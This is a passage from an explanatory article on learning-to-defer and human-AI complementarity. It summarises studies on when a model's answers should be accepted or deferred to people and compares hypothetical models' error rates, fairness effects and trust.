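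*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes a team in which the user sees the model's answer and confidence, then accepts the answer or solves the case alone. In the main version, a correct decision earns 1 point, a mistake loses 1, and the user loses half a point for the effort of solving a case. A user who is always right therefore earns 0.5 by solving a case and should accept an answer only when the model is at least 75% confident. Below that level, the user solves the case, so the model's accuracy makes no difference to the team. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained models to maximise the team's expected payoff instead of the models' own accuracy.

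The researchers tried two types of model on four real datasets, covering credit risk, reoffending and death in hospital. The expected payoff rose in six of the eight comparisons, but the payoff users would actually have received fell in all eight. The two measures differ because the expected payoff depends on the model's stated confidence. A right answer given with 99% confidence counts for more than one given with 80%, although the user earns the same point for either. On one credit dataset, the new models were never confident enough for the user to accept an answer, so the user solved every case alone and earned 0.50 points on average, compared with about 0.57 with the ordinary models. Clear gains in the actual payoff appeared only on an artificial dataset designed to illustrate the idea. The users were hypothetical, and the researchers assumed that they chose rationally and were equally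 accurate on every case.

Deferral can also help without any change to the model. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on a diagnostic model and when to defer to clinicians. Compared with British breast screening, in which two people read each X-ray and an arbiter settles disagreements, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives with the same false-negative rate and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The test used existing, de-identified mammograms, so it does not show how clinicians would perform if they saw only the cases CoDoC sent them.

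Liu and colleagues used an even simpler rule on their small pictures, replacing the standard classifier's answer with an annotator's whenever the classifier's confidence was 60% or lower. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 90.1%, although the annotator alone was less accurate than the classifier. Using the most helpful second classifier instead of the annotator raised accuracy to only 87.3%.

A better rule can also reduce human work. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) describes a method that uses the uncertainty of each diagnosis to decide which patients to send to experts. For fluid around the lungs, it sent 36% of patients, compared with 69% for ordinary learning to defer. Both methods reached the same F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

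### Newer methods for language models

These early experiments used small classifiers with a fixed list of answers. Language models give open-ended answers, and most organisations that use them cannot retrain them. In recent theoretical work, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) extends deferral to several experts, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends it to experts who receive advice. But Shi and colleagues' confidence-based routing lacked a useful signal for choosing between answers, and better theory does not supply one.

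Noorani and colleagues' method makes being right where people are wrong a requirement. It limits how often the model's set of answers may drop a right answer the person had or fail to add one the person missed. A set of every possible answer would meet these limits but be useless, so the simplest version of the method, which covers a single exchange, also keeps the sets as small as possible. In longer conversations, the user can decide what counts as having had the right answer, such as proposing it once or keeping it for two rounds. The method changes only which answers the sets include, so it works even when the model can't be retrained.

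A model that often disagrees with people when they are wrong may still not make them more accurate. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* describes a version of Llama 3.1 trained to recognise and explain uncertain diagnoses. Medical experts diagnosed 200 cases and got 162 right. The model disagreed with 28 of their 38 wrong diagnoses and only 14 of the 162 right ones, so its disagreement was a strong sign of an error. With its help, the experts' explanations improved, but their diagnoses were not substantially more accurate. Experts were more accurate than the model alone. If that was also true of the experts in this comparison, the model must have been wrong in more than half of those 28 disagreements, so its disagreement would often have indicated an error without supplying the right diagnosis.

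### Making errors easier to predict

A developer could instead train a machine to make errors that people would expect. Such a machine would fail mainly on B, which people find hard. Suppose model 3 errs on 5% of A and 15% of B, giving it the same 10% overall error rate as model 1.

One method is to train a classifier on the full range of people's answers. If 35 of 50 people call a blurred picture a cat and 15 call it a dog, the classifier learns to give "cat" a probability of 70% and "dog" 30%. This makes the classifier less confident where people disagree, but also teaches it the mistakes they share.

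Another method is to change the weight on training cases that people get right. A weight below 1 makes errors on these cases count for less, as in Mozannar and Sontag's method. A weight above 1 makes the model avoid errors that would seem obvious to people. (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues' penalty for incompatible updates works in a similar way.) If human and model errors are independent within each kind of case, the weight determines which of the three models has the lowest training loss:

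| Weight on cases people get right | Model with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.1 | Model 2 |
| Between about 0.1 and 1 | Model 1 |
| Above 1 | Model 3 |

At a weight of 0, only joint errors count. Model 2 has the fewest, at 1.2% of cases, compared with 1.8% for model 1 and 2.4% for model 3.

A third possibility is to train for what people expect of the model, which need not match what they find hard themselves. Vafa and colleagues argue that the best language model is the one whose successes people can predict most reliably. They also prove that a weaker model can do better than a stronger one for some pattern of use, as in their calculus example, unless one of the two is always right or always wrong. A developer could use Vafa and colleagues' predictions of people's expectations to penalise errors most heavily where people expect success, though the researchers did not train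 a model to match those expectations themselves.

Liu and colleagues expect that a classifier with more human-like errors would at first be less accurate than today's best classifiers. They suggest pairing it with an ordinary classifier. The human-like classifier could then take over the human's role, so the pair could run without people.

### Which aim suits which team

The better aim depends on who checks the machine and what they know about it. Suppose that, instead of the original human, a specialist who never errs has time to check half the cases:

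| | Model alone | Original human decides A | Specialist checks B | Specialist checks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 7.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Model 2 | 14.5% | 4.5% | 12.5% | 2% |
| Model 3 | 10% | 10% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

A manager who expects the model to err where people do will have the specialist check B. That works well with model 3, but with model 2 it leaves an error rate of 12.5%. A manager who knows model 2's error boundary will have the specialist check A, which gives the lowest error rate in the table. Without the specialist, the original human adds nothing to model 3, because the two are equally accurate on A and the human is worse on B.

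Comparing the two aims fully would require an experiment that measures both trust and joint accuracy. Wilder and colleagues used logged human answers and did not measure trust, while Bansal and colleagues had no participants. The closest evidence comes from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment. Participants thought less of the aid that erred where people are usually right, but judging by how often they took its right and wrong advice, it raised their accuracy by about 9 points, compared with about 6 for the aid that shared their errors. The less trusted aid helped more because it contradicted people more often, and they rejected most of its bad advice.

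By the same rough calculation from averages, participants were right about 65% of the time before advice and about 74% with the more helpful aid, which is no better than the aid's own 75%. The experiment suggests that trust and joint accuracy can move in opposite directions, but it doesn't show that either kind of error produces complementarity.

### Practical difficulties

Organisations often know the right answers to many past cases but have human answers for only a few. Mozannar and Sontag tested a remedy using 5,000 pictures that people had labelled and 50,000 for which they had only the right answers. They trained a second network to predict whether a typical annotator would err, and used its predictions for the pictures without human labels. The machine and a simulated annotator together were right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the method that compares confidence and 95.2%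 for the annotator alone. However, the annotator had to decide 48% of the pictures, compared with 21% under the confidence method, so each error prevented took about 23 additional human judgements. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) also address how many human answers are needed.

People also differ in what they get wrong. Suppose a colleague has the opposite strengths to the original human, erring on 30% of A and 5% of B. If she takes over A alongside model 2, the team errs on 17% of cases, which is worse than either model alone. Pooling the two people's answers would hide the problem, because on average they err on 17.5% of each kind. Madras and colleagues suggest that data from many people could be enough, since human decisions share common tendencies. Where people's tendencies differ, the rule also needs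 to choose between people. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) extends its method to teams whose members have different abilities.

Human skills can change after training, too. If every B case goes to the model, people may lose practice at B, and the organisation will notice only when the model is unavailable. People may also improve unnoticed, because they no longer answer B cases. Sending a random 2% of B cases to the original human would reveal either change, but would add about three errors per 1,000 cases. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies rules that continue to learn during use. Noorani and colleagues' method does not assume that people's behaviour stays the same.

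A deferral rule can also make a team less fair than either partner. Mozannar and Sontag used the method that compares confidence to combine a classifier for offensive tweets with a simulated moderator. The classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by 23 percentage points. The gap was 3 points for the moderator and 45 for the two together. To reduce such gaps, Madras and colleagues add a penalty for unequal error rates to the team's loss.

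A machine trained to be right where people are wrong may fail on tasks its users find easy, and such failures can reduce trust. If a router sends all A cases to the human, the human never sees model 2's answers to them. But if the product shows model 2's answer to every case, the human will see it fail on a quarter of the A cases, which they find easy. They may then stop trusting it on B, where it errs on 4% of cases and they err on 30%. If they decide every case themselves, they will be wrong 17.5% of the time, more often than either model 1 or model 2 alone.
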